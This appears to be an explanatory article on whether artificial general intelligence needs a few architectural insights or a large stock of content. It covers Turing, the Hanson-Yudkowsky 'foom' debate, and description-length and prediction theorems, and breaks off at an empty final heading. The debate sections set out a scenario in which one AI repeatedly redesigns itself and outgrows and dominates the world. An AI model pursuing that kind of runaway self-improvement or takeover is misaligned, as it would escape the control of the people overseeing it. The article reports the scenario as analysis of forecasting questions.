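# Does artificial general intelligence need one key insight or many domain-specific components?

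## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do, or learn to do, nearly all the mental work that people do. Some researchers expect that building it will mostly require a few general discoveries about how thinking works, along with data and hardware. Others expect general intelligence to consist mostly of a large stock of specific knowledge, skills and tools, which people or machines must accumulate piece by piece. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky publicly debated the question from 2008 onwards, but the choice between the two approaches goes back at least to 1950.

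### The terms

According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg independently coined it in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. Its meaning still varies. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult and scores systems in ten cognitive domains; GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Forecasters often prefer a target closer to the labour market. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists one called "high-level machine intelligence", meaning systems that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person.

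Because the definition includes the words "or learn to do", it covers both a system that starts with no knowledge of tax law but can master it from textbooks and a system that has that knowledge built in. A definition that covered only one of them would partly settle the dispute in advance.

In this dispute, *architecture* means the general design of a thinking system, and *content* means the specific knowledge, skills and tools the system holds. A procedure for comparing options and picking the best one is architecture. The melting point of ice and skill at solving integrals are content. Content can be built in or learned. A chess program has built-in knowledge if a programmer writes into it that a queen is worth nine pawns, and learned knowledge if it works out this value from the results of its own games. Either way, the fact is domain-specific, because it helps in chess and hardly anywhere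 else.

Most of today's leading systems learn their content in neural networks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes these as layers of interconnected units that transform data step by step. The strength of each connection is a number called a *weight*, and *training* adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. In a network that processes images, early layers may learn to detect edges and later ones faces, though no programmer described either.

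A network with a single weight, w, is enough to show how training works. It estimates the price of a flat as w times the floor area, with area in hundreds of square metres and price in hundreds of thousands of euros. If w starts at 2 and the first example is a flat of area 1 that sold for 3, the estimate is 2, which is too low. The usual training rule moves w against the slope of the squared error, (w − 3)². At w = 2 that slope is 2(w − 3) = −2, so a step size of 0.1 takes w to 2.2. Showing the same example again takes w to 2.36, and further repetitions bring it close to 3. The programmer wrote the rule for adjusting w, but the value w approaches comes from the data. The rule is hardly any longer for a network with a trillion weights.

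A *large language model* (LLM) is a neural network that developers first train to predict text and then train further to follow instructions and solve problems. When the training text contains "The capital of Peru is Lima", training adjusts the network's weights to make "Lima" more probable after "The capital of Peru is". Over trillions of such predictions, the weights come to encode grammar, geography and much else. In *reinforcement learning*, the model learns from its own attempts instead of copying examples. Developers might give it an equation, let it attempt several solutions, check the answers automatically and adjust the weights to make whatever led to the right answers more likely. Bengio and colleagues report that developers use this kind of training for mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked.

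### Three questions in one

The question of one key insight or many components can mean any of these:

1. How many discoveries do researchers still have to make?
2. How much domain-specific knowledge do people have to put in by hand?
3. How much content does the finished system hold?

People who seem to disagree are sometimes answering different questions on this list. For example, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records his view that the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general. If this describes the finished system, it implies that the system will hold a lot of content, but leaves open whether engineers will build the tools one at a time or a single training process will produce thousands of them. Similarly, someone can expect one learning algorithm to be enough without taking a position on how much it must learn before it is useful.

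A short program shows how far apart the answers can be. In *microgpt*, a post of February 2026, Karpathy presented 200 lines of Python that train and run a small language model of the GPT type, the family that includes OpenAI's models. The file contains everything the procedure needs: code to load documents and cut text into units, calculate how each weight affects the error, define the network, update the weights, and train and run the model. "Everything else is just efficiency", he wrote. The network has 4,192 weights, and *microgpt demystifying llms* notes that a production model has hundreds of billions but uses the same core loop. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, describes an earlier, more usable Karpathy project that covers training, operation and a web page for chatting in only about 8,000 lines. Training a model that can hold a conversation takes four hours on rented hardware and costs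 about $100.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is at the other end of the scale. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that it has 1.6 trillion weights and that its first stage of training used 33 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Nobody typed in its information about rivers, case law or organic chemistry. For this model, the answer to the content question is "an enormous amount", even though the learning procedure at its core fits on a few pages.

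It does not follow that one discovery produced all this. Karpathy's 200 lines contain several separate research results, including the network layout and the update rule, and he describes the script as the outcome of several projects and a decade of simplifying, so its length is a poor measure of how many ideas it contains. Even an admiring commentary, *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026), allows that reducing the core technology to 200 lines may oversimplify it. "Just efficiency" also covers many kinds of change. DeepSeek's engineers, for example, kept the transformer, the network architecture behind most current language models, but changed how it handles long texts, how its layers connect and how training updates the weights. With a million tokens of text to work on, the new model needs 27% of the computation per token that its predecessor needed, and 10% of the memory for text it has already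 processed. Part of the disagreement about the number of discoveries is about what counts as one. There are few here if only new principles count, but many if the count includes every change without which the system would be too slow or too expensive to exist.

After the general training, DeepSeek trained a separate expert model for each of several areas, such as mathematics, programming and following instructions. It trained each expert on examples from its area, then used reinforcement learning with rewards suited to what counts as success there. Finally, it trained one model to imitate all the experts. People did not write the content, but they chose the subjects, gathered the material and decided how to mark the work. Whether they put in domain-specific knowledge by hand depends on whether those choices count, or only facts that people write out.

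The number of weights gives only a rough idea of how much a system knows. DeepSeek's smaller model of the same design, with 284 billion weights, does worse on tests of knowledge, which the company attributes to its size. It gets comparable results on reasoning tasks when allowed to think for longer, but still falls behind on the hardest tasks that require it to act over many steps. These comparisons suggest that the volume of stored content matters more for some abilities than for others. However, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that a later model with 552 billion weights has world knowledge comparable to that of the 1.6-trillion-weight model, which is about three times its size, and attributes this partly to better selection of training data. All of these results come from the developer's own tests.

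### Turing's two routes

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Near the end of the paper, he discussed how to program a machine to play it well. He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments, and his numerical estimates are guesses, but they are specific enough to check.

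Turing started with storage, citing estimates of the brain's capacity that ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He inclined to the lower values and believed that only a very small fraction was used for the higher kinds of thinking, and most of the rest for visual impressions. He would be surprised if playing the imitation game satisfactorily required more than 10⁹ digits, at least against a blind opponent. For comparison, he estimated the capacity of the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹ digits. A store of 10⁷ digits was practicable with the techniques of 1950. He was not worried about speed, because the parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do.

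On this estimate, the remaining problem was to write the program. Turing produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if none of their work had to be discarded. At 365 days a year, they would write 1.1 × 10⁹ digits, which is his estimate for the entire store. He was therefore assuming that, with this method, people would have to write every digit and the machine would learn nothing on its own. He thought this would take too long and looked for a faster method.

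Turing's alternative was to program a child's mind and then educate it. He reasoned that an adult mind is the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped it had so little mechanism that something like it would be easy to program. He expected the teaching to take about as much work as teaching a human child. He did not expect to find the right design at the first attempt. An experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, change it and try again. This process would resemble evolution but be faster, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would help.

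Turing described an early form of reinforcement learning for teaching the machine. It should become less likely to repeat what came shortly before a punishment signal, and more likely to repeat what led to a reward. He taught a simple machine a few things this way, but thought his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. Turing also noted that if the teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the machine receives at most about one binary digit of information per signal. At one signal a second, day and night, filling a store of 10⁹ digits would take almost 32 years. He concluded that the machine needed other channels, such as a symbolic language in which the teacher could give it orders. Developers today get around the same limit by training a model on text first and doing most of the reinforcement learning afterwards.

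Turing left open how much the child machine should contain at the start. It could be as simple as possible, or it could have a complete system of logical inference built in. The second kind of machine would still learn from its teacher, but it would have the rules of reasoning from the start, and definitions and propositions would take up most of its memory. In Turing's example, the machine holds the proposition that everything the teacher says is true. When the teacher says "Do your homework now", the machine derives the command as an established fact, and it is built to start the homework as a result.

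In Turing's second route, a child machine starts almost blank and is taught, but once educated it could hold as much as the program that sixty people had spent fifty years writing. His estimate of that amount now looks low, at least compared with the systems that have followed the teaching route. Even at four bits per weight, the precision at which DeepSeek stores part of its network, 1.6 trillion weights take up 6.4 × 10¹² binary digits, about 6,400 times his estimate. However, this figure measures storage rather than useful knowledge, and an LLM learns about far more subjects than a player of the imitation game would need.

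### Why forecasters care

The answer affects how well anyone can predict when AGI will arrive, and whether one team could get far ahead of the others. If a single discovery is missing, it could come next year or in several decades, and steady improvement in existing systems would do little to show which. The team that made it might also gain abilities that no rival could match for some time. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky's forecast of something similar, a "fast, local increase in capability", with "fast" meaning weeks or hours. If a thousand modest improvements are missing, they will probably come from many groups, each holding only a small part, and past rates of progress become a better guide to the date. The content question can upset both expectations. A general discovery that fits in 200 lines is easy to copy once it is out. Filling a very large system with learned knowledge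 takes data and computing power that few organisations can afford, so a lead could come from resources even when everybody knows the method.

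## The debate between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about AI from June to December 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they shared at the time. They debated again in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of the second debate. "Foom" is their nickname for sudden, runaway growth in one AI's abilities.

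At Jane Street, Yudkowsky defended and Hanson opposed the motion that whoever came first in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of the new world than the pioneers of farming or industry had of theirs. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which an AI designs a smarter AI, which designs a smarter one still. Yudkowsky led the audience vote by 45 to 40 before the debate, and Hanson led by 33 to 32 afterwards, as both men lost supporters to the undecided. Hanson counted this as a win but thought it probably had little to do with him, because contrarians usually win such debates.

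Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than the debate's motion suggests. Hanson expected machines to do most of the world's thinking eventually, and he thought the economy might then grow much faster than it does now. He also allowed a small chance that Yudkowsky was right. But he doubted that one small project could get far ahead of everybody else, and he based that doubt on a view about what intelligence is made of.

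### The crux

A few days after the debate, Hanson (2011), in *Debating Yudkowsky*, reduced the disagreement to one question: how "chunky and powerful" are the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking? He meant thinking in general, as opposed to thinking about a particular topic. He then described how such insights could let one team outgrow the world:

1. Many powerful insights remain undiscovered. A brain has to be restructured to use them, so ordinary people cannot benefit by reading about them.
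2. When AI research has reached a certain level, one team discovers such an insight and builds an AI around it.
3. This AI searches for further insights more efficiently than all the other teams combined, even though those teams share their results.
4. It finds another insight, restructures itself and repeats the process until it is extraordinarily good at thinking in general. If the first insight were powerful enough, one step would do.
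5. The AI then learns specific knowledge faster than everyone else. It starts out knowing almost nothing, and a few weeks later it knows more than the rest of the world put together.

In this scenario, a capable mind may therefore still need a great deal of content, but it can acquire that content easily once it has the right architecture.

Hanson set aside the general advantages of computers, such as speed. At Jane Street, Yudkowsky had pointed out that a laptop runs at about two billion cycles a second and the brain at about two hundred. A machine that did what the brain does a million times faster would do a year of thinking in about 31 seconds. Hanson replied that lots of people have such machines in their basements. Speed would help all of them, and the scenario requires an advantage that only one team has. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson kept moving between claiming that no huge improvement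 on human thinking was within reach and claiming that many teams would reach it together. The objection is fair, because evidence for one claim may have no bearing on the other.

In a December 2008 post, Hanson estimated how much growth the scenario required, measuring an AI's ability by something like economic output. The world's population is roughly ten orders of magnitude larger than one person, and the AI would start far below one person, so he guessed that it would have to grow by over twenty orders of magnitude. To do that in a week, its ability would have to double about every two and a half hours. Yudkowsky replied that he imagined some years of work to reach a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of growth before the AI could build things atom by atom, and more growth after that. He added that his core argument would still hold if the runaway phase took two years.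 Hanson thought that a visible two-year process might give the world a year to destroy the AI.

Yudkowsky gave two figures in one evening for the number of insights needed. Early on, he took the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality as a standard for the size of an insight, and guessed that AI needed "about ten more insights" of that size. He called this estimate intuitive and based it on comparing what textbooks already explained with what they left open, but he was sure the number was more than one and less than a thousand. A few minutes later, Hanson said that the takeover scenario required a series of architectural advances like the one that may have given humans culture, and Yudkowsky replied that one or two would be enough. The figures are compatible if the first estimates how many insights researchers still needed before they could build a mind, and the second estimates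 how many jumps on the scale of human origins it would take to outcompete everyone.

### Yudkowsky's reasons

In his post, Hanson listed six reasons that Yudkowsky had given for thinking that powerful insights remain undiscovered:

1. Human mental abilities share a strong common factor, so that people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others.
2. People make many specific errors of reasoning.
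3. Humans completely dominate chimpanzees.
4. Chimpanzees cannot work as scientists in human society.
5. The invention of science allowed progress in many different fields.
6. AGI researchers concentrate on architecture and share little content.

Hanson offered other explanations for the biological points, for example attributing the common factor to mating patterns and human dominance to accumulated culture. The remaining three reasons concern how people think and how research works.

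Yudkowsky's favourite example of a reasoning error was the Wason selection task. Four cards show 4, 7, A and K, and each has a number on one side and a letter on the other. The task is to choose which cards must be turned over to test the rule that a card with an even number has a vowel on its other side. The answer is 4 and K, because either could reveal an even number paired with a consonant. A is tempting but useless, since the rule allows a vowel with an odd number. Yudkowsky found it telling that a brain with billions of neurons fails at something so simple. In 2008 he had gone further and argued that correcting the flaws would be enough to surpass human ability. He thought so little of the mental work in science goes into key insights that the thinking alone could be sped up at least a thousandfold.

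Hanson answered first that any mind must trade accuracy against speed and cost, so cheaper computation would make future minds more reliable without any new insight. It was also not clear to him that people suffer much from their biases in the choices they typically face. His second answer, which he had made in 2008, was that noticing that a car's bumper is too heavy does not tell you how to make a car. This answer is stronger because known errors are good evidence that minds better than ours are possible, but weak evidence of how hard one would be to build. A hundred kinds of error might share one cause or each need a separate repair.

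Yudkowsky argued that science grew from one core trick, experiment, which chemists and biologists shared rather than each inventing their own alternative. People developed specialised skills around it far faster than earlier civilisations had managed. He regarded learning as the same kind of trick. Its ideal form, he said, was Bayesian updating, which raises or lowers the probability of each hypothesis according to how well it predicted what happened. He admitted that no computer can do this exactly over every hypothesis, so a real mind needs a workable approximation. Yudkowsky said Hanson's argument could succeed only if minds need content and there is no master trick for producing it.

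Hanson argued that science needed enough people communicating with one another. He thought others had probably tried similar things many times before on too small a scale, and that nobody's brain had to change for science to work. He gave no examples of these earlier attempts. His claim about brains is stronger, because people teach science to one another. It is unusually general knowledge, but it is still learned and doesn't change the design of the mind. The example still helps Yudkowsky by suggesting that a general discovery can speed up the collection of specific ones. It gives less support to his view that the next such discovery will be about architecture.

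Yudkowsky's last reason was that AI projects wrote most of their own code and used little of what other projects' systems had learned. He compared them to species, whose members share genes with each other but not with other species. If intelligence depended mainly on content, a project that worked alone should have suffered like a country that cuts itself off from world trade, and he saw no sign of that. Hanson replied that the AGI researchers were a small community, and that the vast majority of people in AI spent their time collecting small insights. Universities also discouraged the large team projects needed to integrate a lot of content, because small changes to a big system are hard to publish.

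Hanson expected commercial pressure to push AI developers towards shared standards. The first carmakers did not have to fit their cars to filling stations or repair shops, but once there was a car industry, manufacturers had to follow common standards. Events have supported him, at least on design, since most language models are now transformers. Yudkowsky described the field accurately in 2011, but its habits then turned out to be a poor guide to a mature AI industry.

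### Hanson's reasons

*Debating Yudkowsky* also gives five reasons for thinking that powerful architectural insights are rare:

1. Research on innovation attributes most of its value to many small improvements, and finds that widely useful ones are rarer.
2. Whatever first set humans apart did not immediately let the world support more people. It only made that number grow faster, and the same was true of farming and industry.
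3. New architectures in AI are almost always rearrangements of old ones.
4. Doug Lenat, who built the self-modifying program Eurisko and then the hand-written knowledge base Cyc, concluded that the main obstacle was content.
5. Most successes in AI come when hardware becomes cheap enough to run old methods harder, and most of the recent big ones came from combining many small contributions.

Hanson inferred from the history of growth that the key to each great change was a better way of spreading innovations, and that any improvement in the human brain must have worked mainly by helping innovations spread. Three changes are limited evidence for such broad conclusions, and none of them involved a mind that could redesign itself, the feature that Yudkowsky thinks makes AI different.

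In 2008 Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that would secretly use its own tools to improve those tools until it could enter and dominate most industries. The nearest real example he knew was the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose history he used to support his view of innovation. In 1962 Engelbart proposed a set of computer tools that would help their users build better tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He had the key ideas years before others, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Its tools do not seem to have made it radically productive even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because tools also need "thousands of small insights" that accumulate among their many builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the difference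 lay in how quickly a project's output improves its own abilities. A better mouse does not make its inventor more intelligent, so Engelbart's story is good evidence about the work that follows an insight but weaker evidence about a system that could do this work itself.

Hanson based his claim that new architectures rearrange old ones partly on his nine years as an AI researcher. He said at Jane Street that when someone announced a new model, older colleagues would remember something very similar under another name. They saw the field cycling through the same set of concepts. This evidence is anecdotal, and Hanson presented it that way. Even if it is accurate, it may not support his position, because a field that keeps returning to a small set of concepts may already have most of what it needs and lack only the right combination, a possibility he mentioned himself. Finding that combination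 could then be a large discovery even though none of its parts was new.

Hanson pointed to Watson, the IBM system that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* a few months earlier, and to the AI researcher Peter Norvig, who argued that large amounts of data work better than elegant theories of language. He cited both as recent victories for detail over architecture. Watson was his example of engineers combining many contributions. In Norvig's approach, however, the machine extracts the detail from data, using a program that can be quite short, so someone who expected one learning method to absorb nearly everything could also cite Norvig.

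Cheap hardware is a similar case. If an old method starts to work once computation is cheap enough, its success owes little to any new insight, and one team need not pull ahead, since rivals can buy the same hardware. This supports Hanson, but if the old method is general enough, it could itself be the key insight, discovered before there were machines that could run it. The argument is therefore stronger against a sudden takeover by one team than against a simple recipe for intelligence.

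### A city or a car

At Jane Street, Hanson compared the mind to New York. If planners listed everything wrong with the city's layout and built a better one in the desert, he predicted, few people would move there, because a city is good mostly through having lots of people in it doing lots of specific things. He said there is nowhere in New York you can go to see its "betterness". Yudkowsky thought intelligence was more like a car, a machine with a design and a function. He still saw the brain as a number of major systems working together, each with its own task, much as the body has one heart instead of a hundred small ones.

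Neither comparison proves much. People stay in New York partly because other people do, whereas a new mind can simply copy existing knowledge. A car's speed and reliability come from many small refinements as well as from the idea of an engine that turns wheels.

Eight years later, Hanson gave AI Impacts a more careful version of his argument. He used "tools" broadly, to include what people learn at school or work and what gives one company or nation an advantage over another. He said that in all these areas a few tools are very general, but most of the total value lies in the many specific ones. If a typical innovation improves some tool by some percentage, most innovations will improve a specific tool and add only a little to the whole. Even a large improvement to a general tool will be a small part of the total. Progress in AI should follow the same pattern unless intelligence is an exception.

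Suppose, for illustration, that a mind has one general tool that accounts for 10% of its performance and ninety specific tools that account for 1% each. Improving one specific tool by 20% raises total performance by 0.2%, and the same improvement to the general tool raises it by 2%. Even doubling the general tool's contribution raises the total by only 10%, so no single discovery can transform this mind.

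The calculation adds up the tools as if each worked separately, but a tool for learning is used to make the other tools. If a better way of learning improved all ninety specific tools by a fifth, the total would rise by 18% before counting any direct benefit. Yudkowsky had raised this possibility with his master trick, and it could be true even though most tools in daily use are specific.

Hanson considered whether intelligence might be an exception, and whether researchers had found only small improvements because they had not yet reached the "mother lode". That would require intelligence to be simple underneath, with perhaps ten large pieces instead of 100,000 small ones, and he saw no good reason to believe it. He suspected that people get the idea from academic subjects, where a few elegant principles can seem to explain everything, and from picturing intelligence as whatever made the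 mathematician John von Neumann exceptional. He argued that organisms, firms and nations compete through many small advantages, and that even insect intelligence is largely the ability to do many small things robustly in complicated surroundings. His remarks about von Neumann may explain why the belief in a simple essence is popular, but they are not evidence against it.

### Content, not a list of algorithms

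According to the Hanson and Yudkowsky transcript, Hanson said that what makes a brain powerful is "largely about content", and that fast growth requires a big base to start from. He acknowledged that there were architectural insights to find, but did not think they added up to enough. People often misstate his side by summarising the debate as a choice between one or two major insights and a large number of algorithms that researchers must discover one by one.

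This difference affects how well Hanson's view holds up against later systems. A model that learns billions of facts and habits through a short training program would refute the claim that researchers must write thousands of algorithms, but not the claim that a mind needs a vast stock of content.

Some of Hanson's own remarks allow the misreading. When Yudkowsky pointed to his head and spoke of the algorithm inside it, Hanson answered that there were millions of algorithms in there and that laptops were slowly acquiring more of them. He also said he would call most of an improvement made of a million little pieces content, even if Yudkowsky called it architecture. His distinction between content and architecture therefore depends partly on size, and a critic could say this makes his position hard to refute.

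Hanson described one way that all of a mind's content could arrive at once. In whole-brain emulation, engineers would scan a person's brain and run a detailed model of it on a computer. Hanson said that an almost correct emulation would not work at all, while a correct one would have everything the person had. If computing were already cheap when the first team succeeded, that team could run many fast copies. Hanson agreed that this came closer to Yudkowsky's fears, but he thought it relatively unlikely that computing would be cheap enough by then. His example shows that a mind could consist mostly of content and still appear suddenly, although the debate usually linked content with gradual progress.

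### Many insights, one arrival

The dispute resumed in 2017 over AlphaGo Zero, a program that mastered the board game Go without human examples. Someone in the online discussion proposed a position between the two, arguing that general reasoning about the real world is complicated and will take many different insights and techniques, but that researchers will not achieve it by building a good artificial surgeon, then a chemist, then a programmer. Evolution never selected people for chemistry or computer science, and those skills were by-products of other abilities. On this view, an AI with the underlying abilities should likewise become capable of all the professions at about the same time, possibly with few useful products along the way.

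Another participant agreed that the brain has no module for chemistry but denied that this implies a single general mechanism. A carpenter has no special tool for making wardrobes, but can make almost anything by combining saws, drills and screwdrivers, each of which does one narrow job. A mind could likewise be general by having enough partial tools to cover most problems.

The toolbox reply shows that broad ability need not come from a single mechanism. It does not show that ability would grow smoothly, because that depends on how many tools each job needs. Suppose there are ten tools and one job for every possible set of three, which makes 120 jobs. Someone with five tools can do 10 of them, with eight tools 56, and with nine tools 84, so each of these additions helps and the tenth tool causes no sudden jump. If there is instead one job for every possible set of eight, there are 45 jobs.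 Eight tools are enough for only one of them and nine tools for nine, but the tenth tool raises the total to all 45. Yudkowsky had made a similar point using a telephone number, which will not reach the person you want if only 90% of its digits are right.

This is awkward for Hanson, who, as AI Impacts noted, believes that the brain uses many modules for each task. The more modules a task needs, the more a mind made of specific tools can behave like one that lacks only a final piece. In practice, the jump in ability would probably be more gradual than in the example. A crude tool often does part of a job, and a person can do the steps a machine cannot, so incomplete systems can be useful long before they are general.

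### What would count against each side

Hanson told AI Impacts that examples of single large innovations that made a big difference to a system's performance could change his view of intelligence. Evidence of important architectural differences between human brains and those of other primates would particularly influence him. He agreed that AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, was a bigger step than smooth progress would produce, but thought it no more of an outlier than other advances in seventy years of computing. He did not say how large an innovation would have to be to change his view, and without a threshold fixed in advance, almost any single advance could be judged the same way.

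At Jane Street, Yudkowsky said the foom scenario would fail if no architecture could improve on the brain, nothing could run faster than the brain, and nothing could produce content faster than civilisation has. This test is too easy to pass, because the scenario survives if any one of the three conditions is false. His prediction about how AI would arrive is easier to prove wrong. He expected the first AI that really worked to be a one-of-a-kind prototype from a single research project, with a large advantage from the start. If many competing groups instead improved AI until it matched people at nearly all mental work, and no group ever gained a commanding lead, he would have been wrong about the takeover and probably about the size of the insights as well.

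Even that outcome would not settle what intelligence is made of, because a powerful general insight might leak to everyone before its discoverers could use it. Researchers could test the question more directly by changing one ingredient at a time. They could train an old and a new architecture on the same data with the same amount of computation, then give the old one more data and see which change helps more across many unrelated tasks. Repeated large gains from new designs on the same data would count against Hanson, while evidence that new designs hardly mattered and more data kept improving the old one would count against Yudkowsky's claim that intelligence is mostly architecture.

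## How to measure the knowledge in a system

Hanson's distinction between content and architecture depends partly on size, so applying it requires a measure of size that works equally well for a program, a network's weights and a page of text. Computer scientists have defined such a measure, but nobody can calculate it exactly, and the practical substitutes can produce very different values for the same system.

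### Description length

The *description length* of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces the object and then stops. A million digits of pi have a short description, because a small program can calculate them. A million digits from a fair ten-sided die almost certainly have no description much shorter than the digits themselves. The two sequences look equally irregular and take up the same disk space, so file size doesn't measure description length.

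Most objects, like the dice rolls, can barely be compressed. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits.

Description length is a natural measure of knowledge because it hardly depends on format. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by running a translation program of fixed length, so changing the programming language changes the description length by at most that amount. Description length can also measure how much information one object provides about another. For example, someone who already has the rules of chess needs fewer bits to describe a good chess program, and the reduction is the information the rules provide about the program.

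The fixed difference between languages matters more for small objects. A program that plays chess like a grandmaster is one instruction long in a language with a built-in command for doing so. Any claim that a program is short therefore depends on the choice of language.

No program can calculate the description length of every string. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all possible strings in order and print the first one whose description length is over a billion bits. If the second program is much shorter than a billion bits, it is a description of that string in under a billion bits, which is a contradiction. Trying all the shorter programs doesn't help, because some of them run forever and no general method can identify which. Compression still gives an upper limit. If a file shrinks to 3 megabytes and the decompression program takes up 1 megabyte, the file's description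 length is at most 4 megabytes, but a much shorter description may exist.

### Intelligence in one line

The case for a key insight looks stronger if intelligence has a short description. In 1964, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal method of prediction that comes close to providing such a description. Solomonoff induction considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives a program of l bits a weight of 2⁻ˡ. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* explains that these weights add up to the probability that a universal computer would produce the data if its program came from coin flips.

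Suppose the data are 010101 and only two programs fit. A 20-bit program repeats 01 forever, and a 30-bit program prints 010101 and then only ones. The shorter program gets 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight of the longer one, so the method predicts a 99.9% probability that the next bit is 0. The real method does this with infinitely many programs, so no computer can run it.

Marcus Hutter extended the idea from prediction to action. His ideal agent, AIXI, chooses what to do as follows:

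1. It keeps every program that would have produced its observations and rewards so far, given its past actions. Each of these programs is a possible world.
2. It weights each program by 2⁻ˡ, as in Solomonoff induction.
3. It works out the average future reward of every possible plan, including plans that depend on later observations.
4. It takes the first action of the best plan, observes the result and starts again.

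AIXI has no built-in facts about chemistry or law. According to *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), AIXI's equation fits on one line and AIXI could learn any learnable task, but it is "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". Hutter also designed a limited version that considers only programs that are at most l bits long and run for at most t steps. It needs about t × 2ˡ steps for each action. If l is 300 bits, less than 40 bytes, 2ˡ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

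AIXI therefore supports Yudkowsky's side only if computation is unlimited. We can't tell from AIXI's definition whether the workable approximation that he thought a real mind needs would be another short trick or a huge collection of shortcuts for particular kinds of problem.

### Legg's theorem

Shane Legg asked whether a method that a computer can run could be as general and elegant as Solomonoff's. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that it could not, even with unlimited time, memory and data. He said that a predictor learns a sequence of zeros and ones if it eventually stops making mistakes. His proof constructs a sequence that defeats any given predictor:

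1. Run the predictor before it has seen any data, and write down the opposite of its prediction.
2. Give it that symbol, run it again and write down the opposite of its new prediction.
3. Continue forever. The predictor is wrong every time.
4. The program that writes this sequence consists of the predictor and a few fixed instructions, so the sequence's description length is at most slightly greater than the predictor's.

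For example, a simple predictor might predict whichever symbol has been more common so far, and 0 if there is a tie. It first predicts 0, so the first symbol of the sequence is 1. It then predicts 1, so the second symbol is 0, which creates another tie. The sequence continues 101010, which is an easy pattern to spot, but this predictor gets every symbol wrong.

A predictor that can learn every sequence with a description length of up to n bits must therefore have a description length of at least about n bits itself. Adding randomness to the predictor doesn't remove this limit, because the program generating the sequence can calculate which symbol the predictor gives a lower probability and output that one.

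Hanson could cite this theorem, since it implies that very powerful predictors cannot be simple. However, it limits only what a predictor must contain before it sees any data. A short program that looks for repetition can learn a sequence that repeats the same billion random bits forever, even though the sequence has a far longer description than the program. The theorem therefore doesn't show that designers must build in everything the finished system will know.

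The extra bits also differ from ordinary knowledge. Legg constructed a predictor that learns all sequences of up to n bits and is only slightly longer than n bits. Nearly all of its length is one huge number, which records how many programs of up to n bits keep producing symbols forever. The predictor runs all the programs in parallel and uses this number to determine how many to wait for. The number contains no facts about subjects such as chemistry, and nobody could look it up.

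Legg also showed that only sequences that take an extremely long time to compute require a long predictor. A single predictor of fixed length can learn every sequence for which some program produces the first n symbols in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large enough n. That covers practically any sequence a real computer could generate. After seeing n symbols, the predictor tries all programs of up to n bits, running each for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps, and uses the first one whose output matches them. For 100 symbols, this takes up to about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps.

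A short general learner therefore exists, but it is too slow to be practical. Legg noted that a similar theorem holds when the measure of complexity includes both length and running time. A method that can predict everything up to a high complexity by this measure must itself be highly complex, but the theorem doesn't establish how much of that complexity comes from stored knowledge and how much from computation.

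Legg's last theorem is that, within any fixed system of mathematical axioms, no one can prove that a particular predictor learns everything up to a given level of complexity once that level is high enough. Legg estimated this limit at around 1,000 bits under reasonable assumptions, and concluded that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. This makes it less likely that someone will derive a complete design for AGI on paper, but researchers could still find a short one by experiment.

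### What the no-free-lunch theorems add

People sometimes use the no-free-lunch theorems to argue that general intelligence is impossible without specialised knowledge. The theorems show that all learning algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. For example, if a binary sequence begins 111 and every possible continuation counts equally, half of the continuations have a 1 next and half have a 0, so the first three symbols don't help predict the fourth. A system can learn only if it assumes that some continuations are more likely than others.

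The average gives equal weight to every conceivable problem, and the counting argument above shows that nearly all of them have no pattern. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) argues that real problems share a lot of structure, and that a preference for simple explanations is enough to learn simple patterns. That preference can be stated in one line and favours no particular subject. The theorems therefore show that a mind needs at least one built-in assumption, but not that it needs thousands or that any must be domain-specific.

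More specific assumptions can still reduce the amount of data a system needs. The one-weight network that estimated the price of a flat had a built-in assumption that price is proportional to area, so a single sale was enough to set its weight and estimate the price of a flat of any size. A system without this assumption would need many sales of different sizes to learn the same rule. Built-in knowledge and data can partly replace each other, so a fair measure of learning ability has to count both.

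### Skill relative to what went in

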